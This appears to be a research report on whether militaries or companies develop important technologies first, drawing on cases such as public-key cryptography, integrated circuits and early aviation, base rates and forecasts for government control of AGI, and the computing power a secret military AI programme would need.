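The Army did not control the atomic bomb project for long. After a bitter argument in Congress, the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 transferred the project to a commission of five civilians, though the government kept its monopoly over atomic research and development. The American lead over other countries ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that its spies at Los Alamos had helped it build.

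### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. A government had to deliver keys to every embassy, ship and regiment without an enemy copying them. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key that anybody can use to lock a message and keeps a different key that unlocks it.

James Ellis of GCHQ got the idea from a wartime Bell Labs paper on securing telephone calls. The paper described a scheme in which the person receiving the call added random noise to the line and then subtracted it, so an eavesdropper heard only noise. Ellis noticed that the caller didn't need to know any secret. In a 1970 internal report, he argued that written messages could be secured the same way, but he had no practical method.

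Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. A toy example with the primes 3 and 11 goes like this:

1. The receiver publishes the product, 3 × 11 = 33, and an exponent, here 3.
2. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
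3. The receiver, who knows the primes, calculates (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. The number 7 works, since 3 × 7 = 21.
4. The receiver calculates 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which is the message.

An eavesdropper could do the same by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, which is easy, so real keys use primes with hundreds of digits. Cocks used a special case of this method, with the product of the primes as the exponent. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

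In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public keys and a method equivalent to Williamson's. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT announced the general form of Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* confirms that GCHQ said nothing publicly until 1997. That December it began to release papers written between 1970 and 1987. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

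GCHQ therefore kept its secret for more than two decades, but it alone had a practical method for only about three years. It seems to have gained little from those years, because the calculations were slow on the computers of the time. Companies later brought the method into everyday use in web browsers and payment systems. O'Reilly comments that the secrecy worked against the inventors. Ellis died in November 1997, a few weeks before the disclosure.

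We know about this case only because GCHQ chose to disclose it. Intelligence agencies may have made other discoveries first and never disclosed them, and a table of known cases leaves those out.

### The integrated circuit

By the late 1950s, engineers could design electronic equipment with thousands of transistors, but workers had to wire the parts together by hand, and a single bad joint could stop the equipment from working. In September 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments showed his managers a working circuit made from one piece of semiconductor. A few months later, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out a version with the connections printed onto the chip, which made it easier to manufacture.

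Both inventions came out of company research. The US Air Force began funding development at Texas Instruments in 1959, after Kilby had a circuit to demonstrate, and in 1961 it received a small demonstration computer built from the new circuits. Few civilians wanted the circuits at first, because a chip cost far more than the separate parts it replaced. Saving a few ounces mattered a great deal in a missile but little in a radio or an office computer.

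According to figures the economist John Tilton published in 1971, the US government bought every integrated circuit that American firms produced in 1962. Its share fell to 72% in 1965 and 37% in 1968, while the average price fell from about $50 to a little over $8 and then to $2.33. Total sales grew from about $4 million in 1962 to $312 million in 1968, so the government's spending on chips rose nearly thirtyfold even though its share of the market shrank.

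These figures count all government equipment, including NASA's. Two of the largest early customers were the Air Force, for its Minuteman II missile, and NASA, for the guidance computer used in the Apollo moon landings. Even the best-known case of military buying therefore depended partly on a civilian agency.

Government money paid for factories and experience that made chips cheap enough for everyone else. But Texas Instruments and Fairchild, not the Pentagon, decided what to make, and they sold to anyone who could pay. Like the imaginary AI company Halden, they gave a government early access but kept control.

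The blogger alexwasburne, in *The US can lose the modern tech arms race*, contrasts the atomic bomb, which federal money paid for, with semiconductors, which the private sector developed with venture capital and revenue from successful products. This is right about who invented the technologies, but it leaves out who bought the first products.

### The Wright brothers

The US War Department funded an attempt to build an aeroplane, but two inventors without military funding flew first. The department gave $50,000 to Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, whose machine crashed into the Potomac River for the second time on 8 December 1903. Nine days later, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four powered flights in North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds. Their machine cost less than $1,000, which they paid from the profits of their bicycle shop.

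By October 1905 Wilbur could stay up for 39 minutes and cover 24 miles. The brothers thought armies would want aeroplanes for scouting, and that January they had written to the War Department through their congressman. Officials, who had been mocked in the press over Langley, answered as though the Wrights were asking for money for experiments. A second attempt in October also failed. The Wrights also approached the British and French governments.

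Both sides were fairly reasonable. The Wrights wouldn't show anyone the machine before they had a signed contract, because a competent engineer could copy what he saw, and governments wouldn't sign until they had seen it fly. The brothers didn't fly from late 1905 until May 1908.

In December 1907 the US Army Signal Corps asked for bids on an aeroplane that could carry two people at 40 miles an hour and stay up for an hour. The Wrights won a $25,000 contract. During the trials in September 1908 a propeller broke and the machine crashed, killing Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, the Army's observer. The Army accepted an improved machine on 2 August 1909 and paid $30,000 for it, including a speed bonus.

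That was more than five and a half years after the first flight, and by then several Europeans were flying too. Militaries still became important to aviation later. Italy used aeroplanes in Libya in 1911, and the countries fighting the First World War built well over 100,000, far more than any civilian market would have bought.

### What separates the cases

The twelve cases suggest four factors that might decide who gets a technology first: whether civilians can pay for it, whether its developers can keep it secret, whether it needs a scarce material or site, and whether a major war is under way.

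Whether civilians would pay is the condition that best fits the table. In the first eight rows, no civilian customer would have paid for the earliest useful version. Hülsmeyer's ship detector worked, but shipping companies wouldn't buy it. By contrast, AT&T wanted transistors to replace unreliable valves in its telephone exchanges, research agencies and then drug companies paid for recombinant DNA, and hobbyists bought small drones. The aeroplane is the one exception, since it had no civilian market in 1903 but was cheap enough for two bicycle makers to build. The condition may therefore be more accurate if it says that militaries get a technology first when nobody else can afford to build it.

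A major war was under way in three of the four military-first cases: the bomb, the early computers and the V-2. None of the other nine technologies first appeared during a world war. War makes a government willing to spend heavily on something that may fail. GPS shows that a government can also do this without a major war, although more slowly. The Pentagon approved the system in 1973 and declared it fully operational in 1995.

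Technologies that needed scarce inputs also tended to reach militaries first. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and rockets, satellites and GPS need launch sites, which only states had at the time. None of the technologies in the last eight rows needed comparable inputs. The early computers are an exception, since they reached militaries first even though their parts were mostly ordinary telephone and radio equipment. Scarce inputs matter even more for keeping a technology from others than for getting it first. A country that has stolen a bomb design still needs plants like those at Oak Ridge or Hanford to make the uranium or plutonium.

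Secrecy is the weakest predictor of whether militaries get a technology first. GCHQ and the wartime codebreakers kept their secrets for decades, but the Wrights, who were private citizens, also kept theirs for years. Radar engineers in Britain, Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries worked in secret in the 1930s and built similar equipment within a few years of each other. Secrecy can stop people from copying a discovery, but it does little to stop them from making it themselves when the basic science is public, as the Franck group argued about the bomb.

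These counts are only suggestive, because anyone who already knows the outcomes can choose conditions that fit them. To support a forecast, a frequency would have to come from cases that nobody had picked for being interesting.

### Spin-off and spin-on

When a technology passes from military to civilian use, economists call it spin-off. The opposite movement is spin-on.

The standard example of spin-off from military to civilian use is ARPANET. The Pentagon's research agency was paying for expensive computers at universities across the country and wanted researchers to be able to share them. It hired BBN to build small computers that would pass messages between the large ones. On 29 October 1969, a student in Los Angeles tried to send the word "login" to a computer at the Stanford Research Institute, but that computer crashed after the first two letters.

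A Pentagon agency owned and controlled ARPANET, but academics used it first, the reverse of what happened with the integrated circuit. The agency also let the engineers publish the network's technical rules, so others could build compatible networks. In 1975 the company Telenet opened a public network that worked on the same principle, and the Pentagon transferred ARPANET to its communications agency. In 1983 the armed forces moved their sites to a separate network, and the rest of ARPANET became part of the early internet.

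GPS technology passed from the military to civilians, and also from civilians to the military. The Pentagon built GPS for navigation and targeting, and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. But in the Gulf War of 1991, the US Army had too few military receivers, so it bought thousands from commercial suppliers. The Pentagon temporarily turned off the deliberate errors so that its soldiers could use these receivers.

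There is good evidence that spin-on, the military adoption of civilian technology, has become more common since the 1960s. According to the Congressional Research Service, American defence research made up about 36% of the world's research and development in 1960 and less than 4% in 2016. The US military now buys perhaps 1 or 2% of the world's chips. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed services to prefer commercial products to ones built to military standards. In 2010 an Air Force laboratory built a supercomputer from more than 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles, which were cheaper than specialised processors. Since 2014, Ukrainian soldiers have found targets and dropped grenades with drones designed for wedding photography.

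The Pentagon's share of spending fell mainly because companies and other countries began to spend far more, but a small share of a huge total can still buy a lead in a particular field. Armed forces remain ahead in stealth aircraft and nuclear submarines, which have no civilian buyers. Spin-on dates back at least to the 19th century, when armies adopted railways and the telegraph from civilians, as they later did the aeroplane. The decades after 1940, when so much new technology came out of military budgets, may have been unusual.

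### How far does the nuclear analogy fit AI?

Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that people have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that nuclear weapons seem to have become the prevailing comparison. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

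Someone who says AI is like the atomic bomb may be making one or more separate claims: that it is as dangerous, that rival states will race for it, that governments can restrict it in the same way, or that a government will build it.

The Irish Times column *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) defends the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons by arguing that AI could disrupt the computer systems that nearly everything depends on, or help someone design a lethal pathogen. These are good reasons to take AI as seriously as nuclear weapons, but we can't infer from them who will have it first, since a private company can also own something dangerous.

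Gibbons draws a more specific comparison between nuclear weapons and AI. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. She notes that, unlike a bomb, which does its damage directly, a released model does most of its damage later, when malicious people use it. Because her comparison gives a chief executive the president's role, taken literally it counts against the idea that militaries control the strongest AI.

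The analogy between AI and the atomic bomb is weakest on who builds the technology. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses that the US government started the bomb project and oversaw all of it. Poneman's *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) says that the main actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are private. Poneman mentions an estimate that AI is worth $14 quadrillion, more than a hundred times what the world produces in a year, and sensibly adds that this may be wildly overstated. Even a thousandth of that amount would give companies reason to invest without military funding.

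The historian Adam Tooze focused on this difference in a *Financial Times* article on 2 October 2026. In *Against historic normalization*, his own account of the article, Tooze (2026) says that political economy separates AI from the Manhattan Project. He says the bombmakers wrestled with their consciences, whereas "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" drive today's dangerous technologies. He also passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. DuPont's one-dollar profit fits his argument well.

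Tooze argues persuasively that a government that stopped or seized the AI companies would alarm investors and pension funds, a problem Roosevelt never had to consider. But a government that was frightened enough might do it anyway.

He also objects to historical analogies in general. He says people turn to them when they are uncertain and tend to choose stories that end reassuringly, so they talk more about the Manhattan Project than about Hiroshima. This seems a fair criticism of politicians who promise a second Manhattan Project, but less fair of researchers who study the arms race that followed, because that story is not reassuring.

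Another objection to the nuclear analogy is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, while a nuclear weapon does one thing. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this difference is so basic that policy based on the analogy is conceptually flawed. The difference also matters for who gets the technology first, because a state loses very little economically by keeping bombs from civilians, but if it kept strong AI from them, it would lose most of the medicine, software and cheap office work that made the technology valuable.

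The best case for comparing AI to fission starts from how civilian fission also looked at first. In early 1939, university scientists were studying it and publishing their results in journals, and no army had a substantial programme. Three and a half years later, the US Army was in charge. A forecast based only on who was doing the research in 1939 would have been wrong, and the same method could fail for AI now.

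AI also depends on scarce physical inputs, which tended to favour the military in the cases in the table. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, several of which treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium and plutonium. Few companies can make these chips, and a state that controlled them could decide who trains the next model. The largest clusters of them are also hard to hide. According to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, Elon Musk's company xAI is building data centres around Memphis that need about as much electricity as a large power station produces.

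The parallel between chips and uranium no longer holds once a model has been trained. Someone who steals the plans for a bomb still needs uranium, but someone who steals a trained model needs far fewer chips to run it than its makers needed to train it. Controlling chips could therefore help a military get strong AI first, but it would help much less in keeping others from getting it later.

AI development also resembles the Manhattan Project in being a race. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He thinks only financial and physical limits constrain them. The Manhattan Project's race with Germany was largely imaginary after 1942, but fear of losing it was enough to keep the project funded. A government might similarly take control of AI because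 it believed a rival was close behind, whether or not one was.

Nuclear history also suggests that a technological lead may not last long. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, important ideas in AI would leak to rivals, who would stay close behind. GCHQ's experience suggests that rivals might also develop the same ideas independently.

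Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that it can be valuable where the two technologies differ, because it is useful to find out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. One difference is timing. The US Army took over work on fission in the summer of 1942, months before anyone had run a reactor and twelve years before one supplied electricity to the public, so nobody had customers to lose. A government that took over AI today would also take over services that hundreds of millions of people already use. A closer American precedent may therefore be the railways, which the federal government seized in December 1917 and returned to their owners in 1920.

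## What base rate does history give?

The base rate here is the share of important technologies that militaries got first. Forecasters start from a base rate, then adjust for whatever is special about the case at hand. To estimate this one, we would need a list of technologies chosen by a rule, and the twelve in the previous table weren't chosen that way.

A researcher on the Pivotal Research Fellowship estimated a base rate of 28% for a closely related question, whether the US government will control the first AGI. The estimate rises to about 30% after adjusting for high costs or a new cold war. The researcher calls the work exploratory and recommends it more to other researchers than to people who want a final answer.

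### Where the 28% comes from

The cases come from an unpublished list that Bill Anderson-Samways, who studies AI policy, compiled in 2023. He looked for three kinds of technology that might resemble AGI: general-purpose technologies, which start with much room for improvement and end up in use across the economy; ambitious technologies, which a serious scientific or engineering field explicitly tried to build and did; and important dual-use technologies. The list has 27.5 innovations from 1886 to 2023.

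Control again means making at least half of the important decisions. Ordinary regulation doesn't meet this test, but a joint project with a company or another country can, and the government doesn't have to own the patents.

An innovation scores 1 if it was under US government control and 0 if it wasn't, though it can score a fraction if several groups developed it under different arrangements. The automobile (1886) and the laser (1960) score 0, the first synthetic virus (2002) scores 1, and the electronic computer scores 0.33. The scores add up to 7.7, which is 28% of 27.5.

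The list was then split by whether each innovation was developed during the two world wars or the Cold War, and by whether it was costly. An innovation counts as costly if its final developer spent a share of the economy equivalent to more than a billion dollars today.

| Group | Innovations | Under US government control | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| War or cold war | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
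| Peace | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Costly | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Because AI is expensive to develop, the author suggests giving the costly innovations more weight, perhaps by counting each of them three times:

(3 × 3 + 4.7) / (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 / 43.5 ≈ 31%

The author admits that the factor of three is a guess, but it doesn't matter much, because ignoring the cheaper innovations completely would still give only 38%.

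The adjustment for war is also small. Suppose that the United States and China are in a cold war for the next ten years, and that 70% of the years after that are peaceful. The rate is then 35% for the first ten years and 0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 35% = 23.8% afterwards. Forecasters at the time gave AGI a 56% chance of arriving within ten years, so the overall rate is 0.56 × 35% + 0.44 × 23.8%, or about 30%. A similar calculation for a mostly peaceful future gives 20%.

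### How little 27.5 cases can show

Suppose first that the list is a random sample of important innovations and that all the labels are right. Even then, chance alone could have produced 28% from quite a wide range of true rates. For small samples, statisticians often use Wilson's formula for a 95% interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is 0.28, *n* is 27.5, and *z* is 1.96, the standard value for a 95% confidence interval. The result is (0.350 ± 0.182)/1.140, or roughly 15% to 47%. The formula is meant for yes-or-no cases, so the fractional scores make this an approximation. The list is consistent with the US government controlling anywhere from about one in seven important innovations to nearly one in two.

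The comparison between war and peace is even weaker. The gap is 34.6% − 19.4%, or about 15 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such a gap, is

√(0.346 × 0.654/15.5 + 0.194 × 0.806/12) ≈ 0.166

or about 17 points. Since the gap is smaller than its own standard error, we would often see one this large even if war made no difference. For a gap of this size to reach twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously, the list would need to be almost five times as long, with about 130 innovations.

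The split by cost has the same problem, with a gap of about 13 points and a standard error of about 20. It also depends on very few projects. If one of the three costly innovations classed as government-controlled were reclassified, the government-controlled share of costly innovations would fall from 38% to 25%, almost the same as for the cheaper ones. ARPANET, at about $675 million in today's terms, fell just below the billion-dollar cutoff.

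War may still matter a great deal. The Manhattan Project happened because of a war, and the author points out that many other wartime innovations on the list were explicitly connected to war too. But this argument rests on the histories of those innovations, and the percentages add little support. The war years also fall mostly in the middle of the 20th century, so anything else unusual about those decades could explain the gap.

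### Which stage is the invention?

Besides the problem of random error, one reader objected that the labels themselves looked wrong. The aeroplane scores 0 for government control, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman were working for the US government during the Second World War. Decoding the human genome also scores 0, although the US government started and directed the Human Genome Project and paid for much of it.

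The author replied that almost all the labels came from Anderson-Samways, who had treated the Wright brothers as the relevant inventors of the aeroplane, and that they had no government affiliation at the time. The author thought the labels might be imperfect individually but should be reasonable on average.

The reader still objected that, by the same reasoning, governments won't control AI either, because Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Frank Rosenblatt invented neural networks decades ago with minimal government involvement. The US Navy paid for Rosenblatt's work, though, which weakens the example. The author answered that nobody knows whether the crucial step towards AGI will be a scientific breakthrough, a huge increase in scale, or a new combination of existing methods, so it is reasonable to use past cases from a mixture of stages. Ideally, one would score government control at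 every stage of each technology and weight the stages by how much they are likely to matter for AGI, but the author hadn't had time to do this.

The reader has the stronger argument about the aeroplane, at least as a guide to AI. By 1943 governments were deciding which aircraft to build and how many, so the label depends on whether one asks about 1903 or 1943. The list isn't consistent in how it assigns labels. University scientists in New York made the synthetic virus that scores 1, but the Pentagon's research agency funded them, so in that case the list seems to give more weight to the funder than to the inventors.

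Relabelling the aeroplane and the genome would raise the total to 9.7 out of 27.5, or 35%, well inside the interval. But applying a stricter or looser rule to every entry could change the figure much more. Carlaw and Lipsey (2022), in *Industrial Policy*, argue that virtually all major new technologies came from cooperation between the public and private sectors. If so, many of the entries labelled zero or one were shared efforts, and whoever assigns the labels has a lot of freedom in choosing them.

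The same reader found the choice of entries arbitrary. "Nanotechnology" is a whole field, while another entry covers one way to extend the range of hosts a virus can infect. The list includes the Standard Model of particle physics but not relativity, quantum mechanics or neural networks. The author shared this concern and blamed a lack of time for most of the omissions. The gene-editing method CRISPR and the F-35 fighter are also missing.

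### Has the government's role shrunk?

A base rate from 1886 to 2023 could mislead us if governments used to control far more innovation than they do now. Sorting the innovations by date into groups of three shows a peak in government control around 1945 but no clear decline. With so few cases, a real decline could easily go unnoticed.

The author therefore also looked at research spending. The Congressional Research Service reported that the American share of the world's research and development spending fell from 69% in 1960 to 31% in 2020. The author traced the 69% to a 1997 government chart that seems to show the American share among only the G7 countries, which did not include the Soviet Union. Among seven of the ten largest economies at each date, the author found a smaller fall, from 52% in 1961 to 39% in 2020.

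The Congressional Research Service's estimate that American defence research made up 36% of the world total in 1960 may also need this correction. If so, the author's figures would reduce it to about 27%, still far above the 4% of 2016. Neither comparison shows how often the government controls what American researchers invent, and research spending includes work on new skincare products and ice cream flavours.

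### Whose government, and which part of it?

The 28% covers the whole US government, including civilian agencies, but the claim is about defence establishments. If the labels are right, the US military's share is therefore at most 28% and probably lower. Relabelling the human genome wouldn't raise that share, because the agencies in charge were the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy.

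The second limit works in the opposite direction. An innovation controlled by another state scores 0, as the V-2 rocket would because the German army controlled it. But the claim that some major power's military will have strong AI first would also be true if China's military had it first, so the base rate for that claim could be higher than the American one.

Contractors completed an estimated 1.67 of the 7.7 government-controlled innovations, or 22%, and government employees completed the rest. This estimate counts the Manhattan Project's scientists as government employees, although many had other affiliations. A government that relies on a contractor may control a system without having the staff to build another.

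### A longer list with higher numbers

Anderson-Samways and Delaney later examined a longer list of 35 American innovations in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* to see whether a government-led project had produced each one. Their test was stricter than the Pivotal author's. The government had to decide when to start and stop development, and it also had to acquire the finished product.

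They sorted the innovations into five groups. The government led 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of dual-use technologies, 63% of ambitious scientific and engineering projects, and 78% of megaprojects (those costing more than 0.1% of US economic output). Strong AI could reasonably belong to all five groups, so a forecaster's initial estimate of the chance that the government leads its development could fall almost anywhere between 23% and 78%, depending on which group the forecaster thinks it most resembles. A statistical model that treats the groups as equally informative gives 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%.

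These percentages don't show that 28% was too low. Anderson-Samways and Delaney left out innovations from other countries, which usually score 0 for US control, and removing zeros raises the average. Their figures therefore cover only who leads a project if the technology comes from the United States.

Price and Siegel studied an even larger set, 40 major innovations since the Second World War, but they assessed the federal government's role in developing new products and industries. A government can support a technology without controlling it, so their cases can't simply be added to the count.

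### From base rates to forecasts

Anderson-Samways and Delaney also ran a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants considered the first AI that makes research on AI methods ten times as fast. Assuming that someone develops it in the United States by 2035, they gave an average chance of 34% that a government-led project would build and acquire it. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%.

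If the government led, participants thought there was a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would be in charge. Multiplying that by the 34% chance that the government would lead gives about a 16% chance of military or intelligence control. This slightly overstates the defence establishment's chances, because it includes the CIA. The historical cases suggest 77% instead of 46%, which would raise the product to 26%. The organisers hadn't calculated the 77% at the time, so participants never saw it.

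Participants who expected a larger military role argued that national security would be the main reason for a government project, and that the defence department has the budget. Others pointed out that the Department of Energy has more supercomputers, and that a military project might have to exclude the foreign researchers that the leading companies rely on. Several thought that the system might arrive before the government could organise a project, or that officials wouldn't be impressed enough by this milestone to act. In that case the government might still lead a later project to build something stronger.

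Eight of the eleven participants said the historical data had led them to raise their estimates, but most didn't change them much. Their first estimates closely predicted their final ones, so the 34% mostly reflects what they already believed.

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus are more sceptical. In 2026 they gave an 11% chance that a government project will develop the first AGI, and an 87% chance that a for-profit company will. The 11% covers all governments, yet it is a third of the workshop's figure for the United States alone. In August 2025, the three leading answers to Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) were Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, with about 74% between them.

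Some of the difference may come from the wording, because a company the state controlled through contracts and legal pressure might not count as part of a government project. These questions may also take decades to settle, so forecasters have little to gain from answering carefully. In Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), the probabilities for six types of group added up to 106%, including 15% for governments.

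Metaculus users do expect governments to try to build AGI. Their median date for the launch of an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programme is February 2028, more than two years before their median date for the first general AI system. Different people answered the two questions, but together with the 11%, the forecasts suggest that a government will probably start such a project before the first general AI system exists, and that a company will probably still be the one to build that system.

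## Who builds the most capable AI, and could a military be secretly ahead?

Companies build the most capable AI systems that the public knows about. This is fairly recent. For decades, the Pentagon was the largest funder of American AI research. Some defence establishment might also have a better system and be keeping it secret, as GCHQ did with public-key cryptography.

### What military money produced

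The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name, but the Pentagon soon became a much bigger funder. In 1962 its research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), hired Licklider to run a computing office. The next year the agency gave MIT about $2 million for a project on shared computers that also supported AI research, and it made similar grants to Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

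The grants had few conditions. In the late 1960s a team at the Stanford Research Institute used this money to build Shakey, a wheeled robot that could plan its own way around a few rooms. The team's method for finding the shortest path, A*, is still common in video games and navigation software. But Shakey was no use to an army, and in 1969 Congress told the Pentagon to pay only for research with a direct military purpose.

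The US military once set out to build something close to strong AI. In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a ten-year, billion-dollar programme to advance machine intelligence. The encyclopedia entry *Strategic Computing Initiative* quotes Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's description of a machine that would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". According to *Computer technology*, a review of their history of the programme in Issues in Science and Technology, DARPA hoped to win over the armed services with robotic vehicles for soldiers, software to help the Navy manage battles, and an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots.

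The programme failed. Many of the researchers relied on expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules, and these coped badly with situations the rules didn't cover. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the history, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. The difference in hardware supports this view. The planned machine would have run ten billion instructions per second, whereas xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, could perform roughly 20 billion times as many operations.

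Strategic Computing had useful by-products. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon used some of the money to develop ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a van by watching a person drive. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that while the programme spent huge sums on AI, Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web with almost no funding. The comparison is a little unfair to DARPA, because the web runs on the internet and, as Bowen acknowledges, DARPA funded much of the early research behind the internet.

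The methods behind today's systems came mostly from universities and companies. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. The network's five best guesses missed the correct label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The team had trained it in under a week on two chips made for video games. Google bought their company the following year.

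In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models now use. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once instead of reading them one by one, so developers can divide the training among thousands of chips. DARPA had been funding some deep-learning research since 2009, but it did not lead or control this work. Anyone, including a defence ministry, could read the paper as soon as it came out, but by the early 2020s the computing power needed to use it was scarce.

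### Money and machines in 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives similar figures, $207 billion and close to $750 billion. By comparison, the Pentagon's entire research and development budget for the 2025 fiscal year was $141.4 billion, according to Cushman's *Pentagon Budget 2026*. The request for 2026 was $142 billion, or $179.1 billion with extra money from a separate bill.

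The Pentagon's AI spending is harder to determine. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems together, including $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal", according to MeriTalk. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* says the $46 billion is for government-owned AI infrastructure and that the administration wants it approved through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. In November, UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* reported that Congress had not yet advanced the reconciliation package.

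These sums are not directly comparable. Capital spending covers buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses, but not most researchers' salaries. The Pentagon's research budget pays researchers, but most of it goes to developing and testing aircraft, missiles and other equipment. The $46 billion is a request for a project lasting several years, while the companies have already spent their $210 billion. Still, these differences are too small to explain the gap, since the four companies spend $46 billion in about three weeks at their third-quarter pace.

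*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) analyzes a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. Companies owned less than 40% of the dataset's total computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The best company systems grew 2.7 times as powerful each year and the best public ones 1.9 times. At those rates, the power of the best company systems relative to the best public ones grows about eightfold in six years.

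The military's share of the known total is lower than 15%, because the public category also includes universities and civilian agencies. The largest public machine, El Capitan, has 22% of Colossus's performance. It does nuclear weapons work but belongs to the Department of Energy, so it is outside the defence establishment on the narrow definition.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing. They think it covers governments better than companies, since governments publish more about their projects. That is probably true of government science laboratories, but a classified military supercomputer would be missing from the dataset.

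Newer figures show even more concentration. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But most frontier developers rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A defence ministry could rent chips too, so its own small stock doesn't prove that it has no large project.

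### What a secret programme would need

In early 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to race China to AGI, addressed a memo to the president. The memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, says the country has no "explicitly named national AGI program" and proposes building a large cluster of AI chips on a military base, under a general. The think tank is well connected, but its staff would have written the same memo if a secret programme existed and they hadn't been told about it.

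A better test is to ask what the programme would need. Colossus had 200,000 chips and required about 300 megawatts, so each chip accounted for

300 MW / 200,000 = 1.5 kW

and 100,000 chips would need about 150 megawatts, as much as 125,000 American households. We can check this from the chips' own specifications. Nvidia's H100, the main type in Colossus, draws about 0.7 kilowatts, and Epoch AI says a data centre typically needs roughly twice what its chips draw. This gives 140 megawatts. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, add up the servers and network equipment and also get about 150.

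But 100,000 of these chips would no longer be enough to take the lead. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the leading systems' chip count grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, their hardware cost by a factor of 1.9 and their power needs by a factor of 2.0. The last column of the table extends those trends by 21 months, from March 2025 to December 2026.

| | 100,000 H100s | Colossus, March 2025 | Leading system, December 2026, if the trends held |
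|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 200,000 | About 455,000 |
| Power | 150 MW | 300 MW | About 1,000 MW |
| Hardware cost | $3.5 billion | $7 billion | About $21 billion |

A secret programme might manage with less than the last column shows. The largest company machines have consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest single training run required. Companies use the rest for experiments, training several models and serving customers. A military with no customers could therefore train one very large model on a much smaller machine. To get and stay ahead, it would also need to run many experiments or get the results of the companies' experiments.

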